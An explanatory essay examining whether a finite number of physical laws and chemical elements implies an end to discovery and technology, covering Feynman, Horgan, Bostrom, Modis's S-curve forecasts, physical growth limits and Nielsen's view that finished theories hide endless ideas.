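# Whether natural laws and chemical elements are finite in number, and what that implies for the limits of technology

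## The argument from a finite nature, and the terms it uses

Physicists describe the material world with a small number of basic laws, and the periodic table lists 118 known chemical elements. Some scientists have concluded from such facts that discovery is a finite task. They argue that people will eventually learn all the laws, try out the elements and find everything there is to find, and that technology will then stop improving. Other scientists, and many economists, accept that the basic laws are few but reject this conclusion. Still others doubt that anyone will ever discover all the laws. The dispute is part of physics and the economics of growth, and it now also affects forecasts about AI, since AI systems do some of the work of research and may come to do most of it.

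Alan Cromer, a physics professor at Northeastern University, published a version of the argument in 1993. Science, Cromer wrote, presupposes a world with its own consistent rules, and "today we know the essential ones". Breakthroughs would still come in fields where ignorance remained large, such as brain research, but those fields too would run dry. The columnist Chet Raymo, who set out this case in Science Musings (1993) in order to attack it, summed it up in a sentence: "There is only so much to learn about nature". With the chemical elements and AI added, the argument has five steps:

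1. The fundamental laws of nature are finite in number.
2. The chemical elements are finite in number.
3. Every technology consists of those elements, working under those laws.
4. So there are only finitely many technologies to discover, and discovery must one day end.
5. AI that speeds up research brings that end closer.

Whether the laws and the elements are finite in number is an empirical question. Even if they are, step 4 does not follow, for reasons that depend on what counts as a law, an ingredient and an invention.

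### Laws, elements and recipes

A fundamental law is a law of physics that nobody can derive from any deeper known law. One example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which covers both a cup falling off a table and the orbits of the planets. A law can lose this status when physicists discover a deeper one. Newton's law of gravity counted as fundamental for more than two centuries, until Einstein showed that it was an approximation to general relativity.

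A very small number of such laws is enough to cover nearly everything that people handle. *The Theory of Everything*, a 2000 paper by the physicists Laughlin and Pines, gives a single equation of quantum mechanics that applies to air, water, rocks, fire and people. It adds up the energy of moving electrons and atomic nuclei and the energy of the electrical attraction and repulsion among them. Its only inputs are the charge and mass of the electron, the charges and masses of the nuclei, and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. It leaves out gravity and nuclear reactions, so it does not describe the Sun.

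An emergent law is a regularity of large or complex systems that is consistent with the fundamental laws but that people have to discover separately. For example, all crystalline insulators carry sound, whatever atoms they contain. Superconductivity is another example. *From the origin of life to pandemics*, a survey of emergent phenomena, describes how the particles in certain materials start to behave collectively below a critical temperature and electrical resistance vanishes. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) estimated that physicists took 30 years to explain this effect after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

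Scientists can seldom deduce such regularities from the equations alone. Laughlin and Pines estimate that the everyday equation can be solved accurately for at most about ten particles, because if describing one particle takes N units of computer memory, describing k particles takes N to the power k. Approximate methods work for much larger systems, but they rely on experiments and are least reliable where experiments are scarce. David Krakauer (2023), in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, restated Anderson's point by saying that chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but those laws do not by themselves determine what chemists find.

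Some writers use "fundamental" more broadly. Anderson considered research on large systems as fundamental as any other, and the science journalist John Horgan, in Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, calls a theory more fundamental the more broadly it applies in space and time. The argument needs the narrow sense, because there may be very many emergent laws even if they arise from only a few underlying ones.

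An element is a kind of atom, defined by the number of protons in its nucleus, which is called its atomic number, or Z. The aluminium in kitchen foil has 13 protons and the copper in household wiring has 29. Isotopes are versions of one element with different numbers of neutrons. The chlorine in table salt is a mixture of two isotopes, which both have 17 protons but have 18 and 20 neutrons. This mixture misled chemists for a long time. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atoms are in effect built out of hydrogen and so have whole-number weights, but chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounted in a 2026 interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen, no chemical reaction would remove the anomaly, because the two isotopes react alike. The difference between isotopes sometimes matters in engineering. Most nuclear reactors depend on uranium-235, a scarce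 isotope of uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. A count of elements therefore understates the number of ingredients available to technology.

A compound is a substance in which atoms of two or more elements bond in fixed proportions, such as water, which has two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom. Bronze is instead an alloy, in which the proportions of copper and tin can vary. The economist Paul Romer, speaking to PBS, traced the Bronze Age to the idea of mixing those two metals into something more valuable than either.

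Romer calls such ideas recipes, meaning particular ways of combining ingredients, steps or ideas into something useful. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, his most modest example is a change in the shape of coffee cups that let one size of lid fit small, medium and large cups. The change required no new element or natural law, but it let shops stock one lid instead of several and got customers their coffee a little faster.

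### What the argument leaves out

The premise that technologies consist of elements working under physical laws describes hardware well but other technologies poorly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, counts language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping as technologies. A sorting algorithm contains no atoms of its own, though every computer that runs it does, and nobody could estimate the number of good algorithms by counting elements.

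The main gap in the argument, however, is that a finite list of rules does not imply a finite list of useful things made under those rules. Ten digits are enough to write infinitely many numbers. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Maxwell's equations, the short set of laws for electricity and magnetism, which describe an infinite variety of electromagnetic configurations.

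To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to add a premise about size or complexity. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) builds such a premise into its model, which treats a technology as a set of components drawn from N available ones. Each component counts once, however often a design uses it, and order is irrelevant, so there are fewer than 2^N possible technologies. That number is finite for any finite N, though usually enormous. The model does not fit proteins or computer programs, in which order matters and parts repeat, and without a limit on length there are infinitely many possible programs. Such a limit is easy to defend, because the matter and energy within anyone's reach are limited. But this premise is about the amount of matter and energy, and it would limit technology just as firmly in a universe with a million elements.

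A finite list does not have to run out, either. Romer put the number of simple four-element recipes at about 330 billion, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. The economist Charles Jones treats the number of combinations as effectively infinite and human capacity to process them as the real constraint. So the claim that discovery must end also assumes that somebody searches long enough to finish the list.

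None of this proves that invention is endless. Most combinations are worthless, and an infinite number of possibilities might include only a modest number that anyone would want. More natural laws would not necessarily lead to more technology, either. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025) considers the possibility that dark matter, the unseen mass astronomers infer from its gravity, consists of one of the particles physicists have proposed. Corbet sees no clear way to turn that knowledge into a technology.

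The step about AI is logically sounder. If the stock of possible discoveries is fixed and AI works through it faster, it will run out sooner. It would run out sooner still in a research explosion, a rapid acceleration of discovery caused by AI systems doing research, including research that improves AI. But "sooner" could mean a century instead of a millennium, or one million years instead of ten million. AI also has to relieve whatever bottleneck is slowing discovery. Nielsen told Patel that AI certainly helps with one type of bottleneck, citing structural biologists' enthusiasm for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but that it doesn't necessarily help with all of them.

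### Number, quality and speed

Debates about the limits of technology often run together four questions:

- How many fundamental laws and elements exist?
- How many useful inventions do they allow?
- How good can the best inventions be?
- How fast can people or AI systems find them?

Horgan's thesis, for instance, is mainly about laws and great theories. He expects no more discoveries on the scale of quantum mechanics or evolution, but thinks scientists still have plenty of details to fill in and practical applications to develop. Someone could agree with him and still expect technology to improve for thousands of years.

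The answers can differ widely even for a single task, such as sending a message from London to New York. The task relies on a handful of physical laws, chiefly those of electromagnetism, but the number of useful ways to send a message, and of things worth sending, has no obvious end. The delay has a hard limit because nothing travels faster than light, which needs about 19 milliseconds to cover the distance along the Earth's surface. That limit is a ceiling, the best performance that the laws of physics allow for a given task. Light in an ordinary glass fibre moves at roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so a cable on the shortest route would come within a factor of two of the ceiling. Engineers therefore have little left to gain in reducing the delay, but they can still improve telecommunications in other ways.

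The economist Robin Hanson similarly distinguishes the number of discoveries from their quality for the economy as a whole. When the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether art would run out, as Hanson expected useful science to, Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that people's descendants will keep finding new and valuable things because the space of combinations is too vast to exhaust. Within a million years, though, he expects each new find to have close substitutes among billions of earlier ones, and the value that "creatures like us" get from each addition to stop rising.

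A limit on the quality of technology puts almost no constraint on how quickly technology improves. The limit on how fast a message could cross the Atlantic was the same in 1860, when a letter took about ten days by steamship, as in 1866, when a lasting telegraph cable cut the time to minutes. Someone who knew that limit exactly in 1860 could not have used it to predict whether the cable was six years away or six hundred.

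Let R be the ratio of the ceiling to present performance, which is the largest improvement still possible. If performance doubles every T years, reaching the ceiling takes T × log₂(R) years. If R is 1,000, that is about 20 years when performance doubles every two years, and about 20 months when it doubles every two months. Physics sets the ceiling, but the doubling time depends on how much effort goes into research and on research productivity, the rate of technological improvement per unit of effort. Both can change a great deal while the ceiling stays the same. The ceiling itself forces progress to slow only when performance is close to it.

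Predictions that growth will stop soon therefore need a growth rate as well as a limit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) argues from physical limits that exponential growth of the kinds seen today must end, and relatively soon. That timing depends on growth continuing at roughly its present pace until then, not on the number of laws or elements.

Slow progress is equally weak evidence of a nearby ceiling. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three kinds of impossibility: what the laws of nature forbid, what is possible in theory but not in practice, and what is impossible only for now because a piece of theory or some necessary data is missing. Possible discoveries and inventions form a branching technology tree, in which later ones depend on earlier ones. One missing piece early in the tree can therefore hold up everything that depends on it until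 someone supplies it, even when every ceiling is far away.

Opinions on the argument fall into three camps. The first holds that discovery has an end, either because the great laws are already known or because civilisation will reach technological maturity, the state in which it has developed nearly every physically possible capability that it could develop. The second holds that a few laws allow endless invention, because no search could exhaust the possible recipes and the emergent laws that come with them. The third holds that there is no last law. This is close to the view of Raymo, who guessed that by 2093 the physics of 1993 would seem as partial as Aristotle's.

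## The view that discovery has an end

People who expect discovery to end disagree about what will end. Those who mean the discovery of great laws tend to think the end is near, whereas those who mean technology expect it to advance far beyond today's level before it stops.

### The discovery of America

In November 1964 the physicist Richard Feynman ended a series of lectures at Cornell University by asking how many laws of nature people would have to guess. He did not know, but he was sure that people could not keep finding new ones for, say, a thousand years. He compared the search to the discovery of America, because "you only discover it once" (Feynman 1965, *The Character of Physical Law*).

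Feynman saw two ways in which the search might end. Physicists might find all the laws, after which every calculation would agree with every experiment. Or experiments might become so hard and expensive that physicists could explain 99.9 per cent of phenomena but would always face one more discrepancy, slower to resolve and less interesting than the last. Only the first ending requires a finite number of laws, since the difficulty and expense of experiments could gradually halt physics however many laws there were. Confirming a prediction can already take decades. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, the year of Feynman's lecture, and physicists detected it in 2012 with a collider 27 kilometres round.

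His reason for ruling out an endless series of laws was weaker. He thought it would become boring to find so many levels, one underneath the other. Boredom might stop people from looking, but it isn't evidence about whether another level exists. The comparison with America has a similar flaw. Explorers were bound to run out of continents because the Earth has a fixed area, but the dispute is about whether the laws of nature are limited in the same way.

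An older version of this view turned out to be wrong. In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange: "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish". Lagrange meant Newton's system, but Einstein later established another.

Feynman did not think that physics was nearly over. In the writer James Clear's online transcript of the 1964 lecture, he adds, "I don't mean we're finished", a remark missing from the book. Physicists had recently found more than four dozen unexpected particles, they could not calculate the forces inside an atomic nucleus, and their best principles gave infinite answers when combined. Once all the laws were known, Feynman expected people to turn to other interests, such as the links between different levels of phenomena, biology, and the exploration of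 the planets. He also expected standards to decline, because philosophers would explain why the laws had to be the right ones and nobody could refute them by asking them to predict the next law.

Alan Cromer went further in 1993 and placed his own generation near the end of the process. He thought people already knew essential rules such as that perpetual motion is impossible, that the speed of light is a universal limit, and that everything consists of atoms. According to Science Musings, he concluded that travel to the stars is impossible, that land travel is approaching its top speed, and that people may never equal the Moon landing.

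Cromer's three conclusions do not follow from those rules. The speed of light makes a journey to the stars long but does not forbid it. Horgan himself calculates that reaching Alpha Centauri at a million miles an hour would take 3,000 years. Light travels nearly two million times faster than the fastest trains, which reach about 600 kilometres an hour, so air resistance and cost limit trains long before relativity does. The physical laws that permitted six crewed Moon landings between 1969 and 1972 have not changed. Cromer may prove right about all three, but the reasons would be engineering and money.

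Raymo instead attacked the premise, arguing that Cromer had confused the laws of nature with people's current formulation of them. He called this mistake "the illusion of finality", after a phrase by the historian J. B. Bury. The distinction is sound, since Newton's formulation did turn out to be incomplete, but it does not show that today's formulation will also prove incomplete. Raymo admitted that he had no proof and preferred the idea of unlimited progress out of optimism and hope.

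### Science as a victim of its success

Horgan made the fullest case for an ending in a 1996 book, *The End of Science*, and condensed it about a year later for Edge. He argued that science faces many kinds of limits. Politicians cut its budgets, and human brains did not evolve to find deep truths. Some of science's own discoveries also restrict what it can do. Chaos theory, for example, showed that many systems are unpredictable in practice. But he thought the greatest barrier by far was science's past success. Researchers have mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and pieced together a history from the big bang to human beings. Horgan believes that this account is essentially true and will still hold in a thousand years. If so, later scientists can add detail but cannot make the great discoveries again.

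Scientists who want a revolution anyway have to resort to what Horgan calls ironic science, speculation that experiments cannot confirm or refute. His main example is superstring theory, which holds that all matter and energy, and even space and time, arise from tiny vibrating strings. He wrote that physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around to probe such strings directly.

This example fits Feynman's second ending better than it fits Horgan's headline claim. If the obstacle is the size of the accelerator, then physics has used up only the laws within reach, and another may well exist. This matters to the argument from a finite nature, because an unreachable law does not support the premise that the list of laws is short.

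In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize by 2020 for a unified theory, which aims to describe all the forces of nature together. Horgan won. The result supports his scepticism about string theory, but 18 years is a short period in which to test a claim about the next thousand years.

### What Horgan means by "fundamental"

Critics accused Horgan of winning the argument by definition, and he conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fundamental". He judges how fundamental a theory is by how broadly it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics and general relativity rank highest because, as far as anyone knows, they have applied throughout the universe since it began. Biological theories rank lower because the only life anyone has observed is on Earth and goes back about 3.5 billion years.

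Horgan's definition fits his own examples awkwardly. He ranks evolution by natural selection with quantum mechanics as one of the supreme discoveries, yet judged by breadth, it is only a local rule. He responds that biology can be more meaningful than physics because it concerns people, but this adds a second standard, which is a matter of taste.

The broadest laws are also not always the ones that physicists regard as underived. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system tends to increase. This law applies everywhere, but it is emergent, because physicists explain it by the statistics of huge numbers of particles. Another emergent law that broad would refute Horgan even if physicists never found another fundamental law in the narrow sense. He was aware of this possibility, since researchers on complex systems were then hoping to find laws comparable to the second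 law. He expected them to fail because he thought much of the disorder in earthquakes, weather and stock markets is real noise that no simple rule generates.

The 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up is a harder test of Horgan's definition. He had said he hoped to see a discovery as important as the expansion itself, but did not believe one would come. Two teams of astronomers found the acceleration within a year or so of his essay, and most physicists attribute it to an unexplained "dark energy" that makes up about two-thirds of everything in the universe. By breadth alone, it is hard to think of a more fundamental finding. Horgan could correctly answer that it changed the big bang theory without overturning it, but that would judge a discovery by whether it forces scientists to revise their basic picture of the universe, rather than by its breadth. Nobody can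 tell whether dark energy will do that until somebody explains it.

### "That's what they thought 100 years ago"

According to Horgan, nine in ten listeners replied that physicists in the 1890s also thought they had finished, before relativity and quantum mechanics were developed. He gives two answers to this objection.

One objection is that the history is false. No American patent commissioner ever resigned because everything had been invented, and physicists at the end of the nineteenth century were arguing about matters as basic as whether atoms exist. Both points are correct, and physicists as a group were not complacent, but some eminent ones were. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established.

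Horgan also answers that the objection rests on bad induction. Modern science is only a few hundred years old, and its greatest achievements came within the century before he wrote. People born into such a period assume that rapid progress is normal, when it may be a fluke. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that progress must continue because it has continued so far.

It does not answer a more modest form of the objection, that people may not be able to tell when they have finished. To a physicist in 1890, Mercury's orbit looked like a detail, because it differed only minutely from Newton's prediction and everything else in the solar system fitted. Feynman used this case in the same lecture to argue that a tiny correction to the results can require an enormous change in the theory. Newton's laws were too tidy to adjust slightly, so physicists had to replace them with something completely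 different. A shortage of visible problems is therefore poor evidence that only details remain.

Horgan does have better evidence than Michelson had. Physicists can now explain why the Sun shines and why copper conducts electricity better than glass, which they could not do in 1894. Present theories have also passed tests over a far wider range of sizes and energies, so a surprise that would affect everyday matter is less likely.

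### "Answers always raise new questions"

Horgan accepts this second objection but denies that it defeats his argument. He says that most of the new questions scientists can answer concern details, such as whether human ancestors began to walk upright three or four million years ago. He thinks nobody can answer the profound ones, such as what caused the big bang or whether other universes exist. For instance, nobody can work out how probable the universe was, because we can observe only one and statistics requires more than one case. He concludes that scientists could run out of great discoveries to make even though some questions will always remain unanswered.

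Horgan's argument is weakest in how it sorts questions, because some are both profound and open to investigation. Horgan himself wrote that the discovery of life on Mars would be among the most thrilling in the history of science, and that a mission that drilled deep enough could settle the matter. The nature of dark matter is another candidate. It is hard to say how many such questions there are, but his argument holds only if there are almost none.

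People have also been bad at judging which questions are unanswerable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something nobody could ever learn. Within about 25 years chemists were working it out from starlight, because each element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum. Feynman told his audience, as a routine fact, that this "fingerprint" shows the stars are made of the same atoms as the Earth. Horgan's hardest question, why there is something rather than nothing, may be different, since it is unclear what observation could help answer it. But his confidence that nobody will ever learn what preceded the big bang seems more like Comte's confidence about the stars.

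### Pure science and its applications

Even if both replies succeeded, they would not show that technology will soon stop advancing, because Horgan's subject is pure science, the attempt to understand the universe for its own sake. He noted that some people who accept his view of the laws compare nature to chess, in which a few simple rules allow a virtually infinite number of games, and he granted the comparison "some validity". Nielsen thinks that a few laws leave invention open-ended, although he and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison credited Horgan in 2018 with foreseeing a slowdown in science.

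Horgan nevertheless suspected in the 1990s that the limits of applied science were also coming into sight. His first example was fusion power, which had become a faint hope after 50 years of research, with optimists expecting an economic reactor to take at least another 50. In 2022 a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no power station yet runs on fusion. He also noted that American death rates from cancer had stayed roughly flat for half a century. Those rates peaked in 1991 and have since fallen by about a third. His third example was ageing, which he thought might prove incurable because it involves the whole of human biology, and whether he was right is still unknown.

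So one of the three forecasts now looks wrong, and the other two are unresolved. Horgan now describes his position more cautiously. He said in an interview with the media site Flux (2026) that he had found applied science hard to predict and had set it aside, though he has been struck by how little progress it has made since.

### Horgan on AI

Horgan first doubted his own thesis because of quantum mechanics, before AI systems were doing much research. In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) recalled that he had once described particle physics as resting on the firm foundation of quantum mechanics, but thought this a joke after studying the mathematics. The theory predicts experimental results extremely well, but experts cannot agree on what it implies about matter, space or time, and physics now seemed to him "ripe for revolution". This is a serious concession, because the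 claim that science's past success is the main barrier to further discovery depends on its current account of nature being accurate.

The same piece describes an online discussion in 2021 at which members of a Harvard philosophy group suggested that AI running on quantum computers might end the slump by unifying physics or explaining how matter produces minds. Horgan replied that he had considered such possibilities in the last chapter of his book, where he imagined an almost godlike computer in the far future. It would try to explain its own existence and fail, because the riddle of why anything exists has no answer. That may be so, but a computer that could not explain existence might still unify physics.

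By 2026 he had not retracted anything. He told Flux that if anything he had not been pessimistic enough, and cited research on consciousness, where there are more rival theories after 30 years of work, not fewer. He allowed one possible exception to his thesis, quantum computing, which he said might have revolutionary consequences, including a better understanding of quantum effects. He took it more seriously than large language models and other recent AI, which he said he hates and regards as a catastrophe for human inquiry. He added that this might be irrational, and that he was poorly equipped to argue about AI because he was trying to stay away from it.

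Two posts from that September show the same attitude. In *Seven Limits of Knowledge*, Horgan (2026) was still teaching first-year students about what science cannot know. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, Horgan (2026) returned to a 2023 *Nature* study that had found science becoming less disruptive, which he had taken as partial support for his view. Belgian researchers had just published a critique blaming much of the decline on faulty data, and the original team had replied that the decline still appeared in the critics' own dataset. Horgan asked Russell Funk, a member of the original team, whether they had updated their data to account for recent advances in AI, and got no answer.

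Smith considers the pessimism out of date. He lists Horgan's book among several works that treated science as being in terminal decline, and argues that AI can do things that human researchers cannot do even in groups. Whether this counts against Horgan depends on which of his barriers actually limits discovery. AI may well overcome one of them, the limits of human brains, but it would not by itself provide an accelerator 1,000 light years around. If the great laws are all known, no amount of intelligence will find more of them. A protein structure or a new drug found by AI would be an application of existing laws, as Horgan predicted, and only a new law or principle of great breadth would refute him.

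In 1964, Feynman considered a primitive form of the idea: a machine that would generate hypotheses with a random wheel, compute their consequences and compare them with experimental results. He thought it would fail because there are infinitely many possible guesses and nature's laws are too subtle to be found "blindly, by machine". This objection to blind guessing hardly applies to a system that has learned which guesses are worth making.

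### Bostrom's completed technology

EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Bostrom's hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. The hypothesis sets no date for this endpoint and does not assume that anyone knows the laws yet.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom limited the conjecture to important basic capabilities. Without this limit, it would be very hard to believe, since it would require someone to invent every possible coffee-cup lid. The limited conjecture covers abilities such as curing a disease or travelling between stars, and a civilisation could acquire all of these while still composing new songs and designing new lids.

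The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue. They would cease if humanity died out, if civilisation collapsed for good, or if a lasting world government banned research. A slowdown would still meet the condition, as would a thousand-year interruption if work then resumed. The conjecture is therefore compatible with almost any history of technology over the next few centuries. This makes it nearly impossible to test, because a believer can always say that a missing capability has not arrived yet.

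It could still be false. Physics might permit some capability that is too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might keep doing research forever but always neglect some line of it because it is dangerous or nobody wants the result.

Technological maturity is the state that civilisation would reach if the conjecture held and the list of important capabilities were finite. Bostrom describes it as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. If the list were infinite, a civilisation could eventually obtain each possible capability and still always have more to obtain, just as someone counting up from one will eventually reach any given whole number but never count them all. Maturity therefore requires that the important capabilities run out or that the remaining ones add almost nothing.

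### The S-curve argument

Forecasters have tried to predict from past growth when the improvement will slow. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had been publishing on growth curves since the early 1990s, and later used them to rebut the writer Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", or runaway acceleration of technology, around 2045. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling.

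The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. It describes anything whose growth is proportional both to the amount already there and to the amount of room left. Rabbits in a fenced field are a typical case: more rabbits produce more young, until the grass runs short. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the time at which growth is half complete, and a the steepness, the size at time t is:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

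Long before t₀, this is almost identical to the exponential M × e^(a(t − t₀)). When growth has reached a fraction f of the ceiling, the exponential is too high by f/(1 − f). The excess is 1 per cent when growth is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, about 15 per cent at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at 50 per cent. Modis considers a 15 per cent gap large enough for anyone to see, and at that point the ceiling is only seven or eight times the current level.

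He argued that a process that has achieved less than about a tenth of its potential cannot yet seriously affect society, comparing it to a seedling that rabbits can still eat. He concluded that any trend that already matters can grow at most about fourteenfold. Computer chips are a clear counterexample. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, and personal computers had already changed office work by then. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, over 70,000 times as many.

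Data from before the curve bends contain almost no information about the ceiling. In the early phase, the ceiling M and the midpoint t₀ affect the curve only through the combination M × e^(−a t₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time therefore hardly changes the early curve. A thousandfold higher ceiling needs a delay of only about ten doubling times. Someone who fits an S-curve to early data can choose almost any ceiling and get an equally good match.

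Modis's own work on world population shows how bad this can be. When he fitted the figures from the year 0 to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, to be reached around the year 2700. He warned that the uncertainty was up to 75 per cent either way. But his fit to the years 1900 to 2009 stays below 10 billion until 2100, which is far outside that margin. The margin allowed for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the long run of early data would point to the wrong curve.

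The method works better once the curve has visibly begun to bend. Modis fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and projected that they would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, which they did by about 1995. AIDS already accounted for roughly 1 per cent of deaths in 1988, a little under half the projected ceiling.

Several of his other forecasts have now failed:

- Modis expected internet use to stall at about 72 per cent of people in the United States, slightly above 67 per cent in the European Union and 33 per cent elsewhere, until a new phase of growth began after a decade or so. The pause never came. About nine in ten people in the United States and the European Union are now online, and well over half of those elsewhere.
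- He thought that chips had less than an eightfold increase in transistors left. The M3 Max has about 30 times as many as Intel's largest processor of 2012.
- He predicted that American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.5 per cent a year from then until 2024, faster than in the previous dozen years.

American oil, which Modis used to illustrate the S-curve, shows why such ceilings move. If total extraction follows a logistic curve, yearly output peaks once and then declines for good. Output peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, but that ceiling applied only to the old methods. After drillers learned to extract oil from shale, production passed the 1970 record in 2018.

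Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows its own S-curve, but argues that another always takes over. Modis replies that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. One of his examples is the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries. That case is convincing because chemists have an independent reason to think that the number of stable elements is limited. For technology as a whole, however, the forecaster is still trying to find out how high the larger curve goes.

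Modis nevertheless tried to fit one. From 13 timelines of great events, beginning with the big bang, he distilled 28 milestones, the latest of which were the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. An S-curve predicted the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, whereas an exponential predicted them in 2009 and 2015. Modis took the lack of an obvious candidate by 2012 as a point in favour of the S-curve. But he had no rule for recognising a milestone, and admitted that one of the timelines consisted of his own guesses. People who regard recent AI as a milestone will think it came earlier than the S-curve predicted, but there is not enough data to determine which curve is right.

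### Limits without a curve

Magnus Vinding, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on near-zero growth, makes a safer argument than Modis because he relies mainly on physical limits, not on the shape of past growth. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it rises about tenfold each century. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that at this rate people would need the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years, and that of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. Fusion reactors on Earth could not sustain this growth for long, since in 1,400 years they would have to produce more power than the Sun.

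Hanson made a similar calculation for the economy. If it doubles every 15 years, it will double 200 times in 3,000 years and grow by a factor of about 10^60. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support as much economic activity as one person does today.

One objection is that value depends on how people arrange atoms, and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. A Go board, for example, has more legal positions than there are atoms in the visible universe. Vinding replies that people pay for the arrangement they get, not for the number of possible alternatives. The large number of arrangements therefore doesn't by itself show that growth can continue. How much more valuable one arrangement can be than another remains an open question, but the difference would have to be extraordinary to sustain exponential growth for thousands of years.

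The calculations show that growth at today's rates must stop, but not that it will follow an S-curve. Growth could continue at full speed until it hits a limit, or fade much earlier for some unrelated reason. Vinding notes that the world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965 and by only about 3 per cent some three doublings later, whereas in earlier history three doublings had normally brought faster growth. He therefore sees a "non-trivial" probability that the fastest growth is already over. But he also considers Hanson's suggestion that the economy might shift to doubling every week or two, in which case it would reach its limits within a century or two.

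A civilisation can also improve steadily with a growth rate near zero. If it added the same amount to its wealth every year, its percentage growth would fall towards zero even though it kept getting richer.

### An end of laws or an end of capabilities

The forecasts of an ending differ widely in their dates. Cromer and Horgan placed the end of the great discoveries in or near their own lifetimes. Feynman allowed up to about a thousand years. Modis expected change to begin slowing around the time he wrote. Vinding puts the limits between one century and a few thousand years ahead, depending on the pace of growth. Bostrom gives no date.

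Horgan and Bostrom could both be right, since Horgan is talking mainly about laws and Bostrom about capabilities. They disagree only over the hardest applications. Horgan thinks that ageing and cancer may be too complex ever to cure. Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that if physics permits a cure, somebody will find it as long as research continues. So far cancer has not fitted either view neatly, since death rates have fallen a long way but nobody has found a cure.

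The second ending is also hard to recognise, because a civilisation could be confident that its technology was complete only if it were confident that its physics was complete. The true laws of nature limit technology whether or not anyone has discovered them. A civilisation might therefore develop everything allowed by the physics it knows and still be far from maturity, if an undiscovered law allows more.

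## The view that a few laws allow endless invention

A civilisation that knew every fundamental law might still have most of its discoveries to make. Michael Nielsen, Philip Anderson, Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch, who all trained as physicists, have each defended a version of this claim. Nielsen argues from the history of computing, Anderson from the behaviour of large systems, Wolfram from simple computer programs, and Deutsch from a theory of what knowledge can achieve.

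### Ideas hidden in a finished theory

Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, told Patel that finding a "theory of everything" would not end physics, as people who hope for one often assume, and he used computer science to explain why. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what it means to compute something. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short table of instructions, and showed that one such machine could do the work of all the others. Nielsen regards this as computing's own theory of everything, and researchers have spent the roughly ninety years since then exploring its consequences.

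His main example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps private a second key that unscrambles it. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used system from 1977, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, anyone can cube it, divide by 33 and transmit the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper needs the two primes to work out the secret 7. These are obvious for 33, but finding them for the 617-digit numbers in common use would take an impractical amount of computing.

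Turing would have understood everything in this procedure, and the theorem behind it dates from the eighteenth century. Yet Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not publish the idea of public keys until 1976, some forty years after Turing's paper. Others later built on it to create cryptocurrencies, which let strangers maintain a shared ledger that none of them controls. Nielsen considers public keys and cryptocurrencies deep ideas, and thinks both were already implicit in the theory of the 1930s.

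The comparison is slightly oversimplified, because Turing and Church settled which problems a machine can solve, while public-key cryptography depends on how long the solution takes. Few people studied that question systematically before the 1960s. The number of steps in any computation does follow from Turing's definitions, so the idea was logically implicit in them, but people had to ask a new question to find it.

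Quantum computing also went unnoticed for decades. Physicists had the main principles of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s. John von Neumann wrote an important book on quantum mechanics and helped pioneer computing, so Nielsen thinks he could have combined the two in the 1950s. Instead, the founding papers came from Feynman in 1982 and Deutsch in 1985. Nielsen attributes the timing partly to the fact that by about 1980 people could buy personal computers and physicists had learned to trap single ions. This example also shows that the 1930s theory of computation was less complete than Nielsen suggests. Quantum computers can solve only problems that Turing's machine could also solve, but they can apparently solve some of them far faster.

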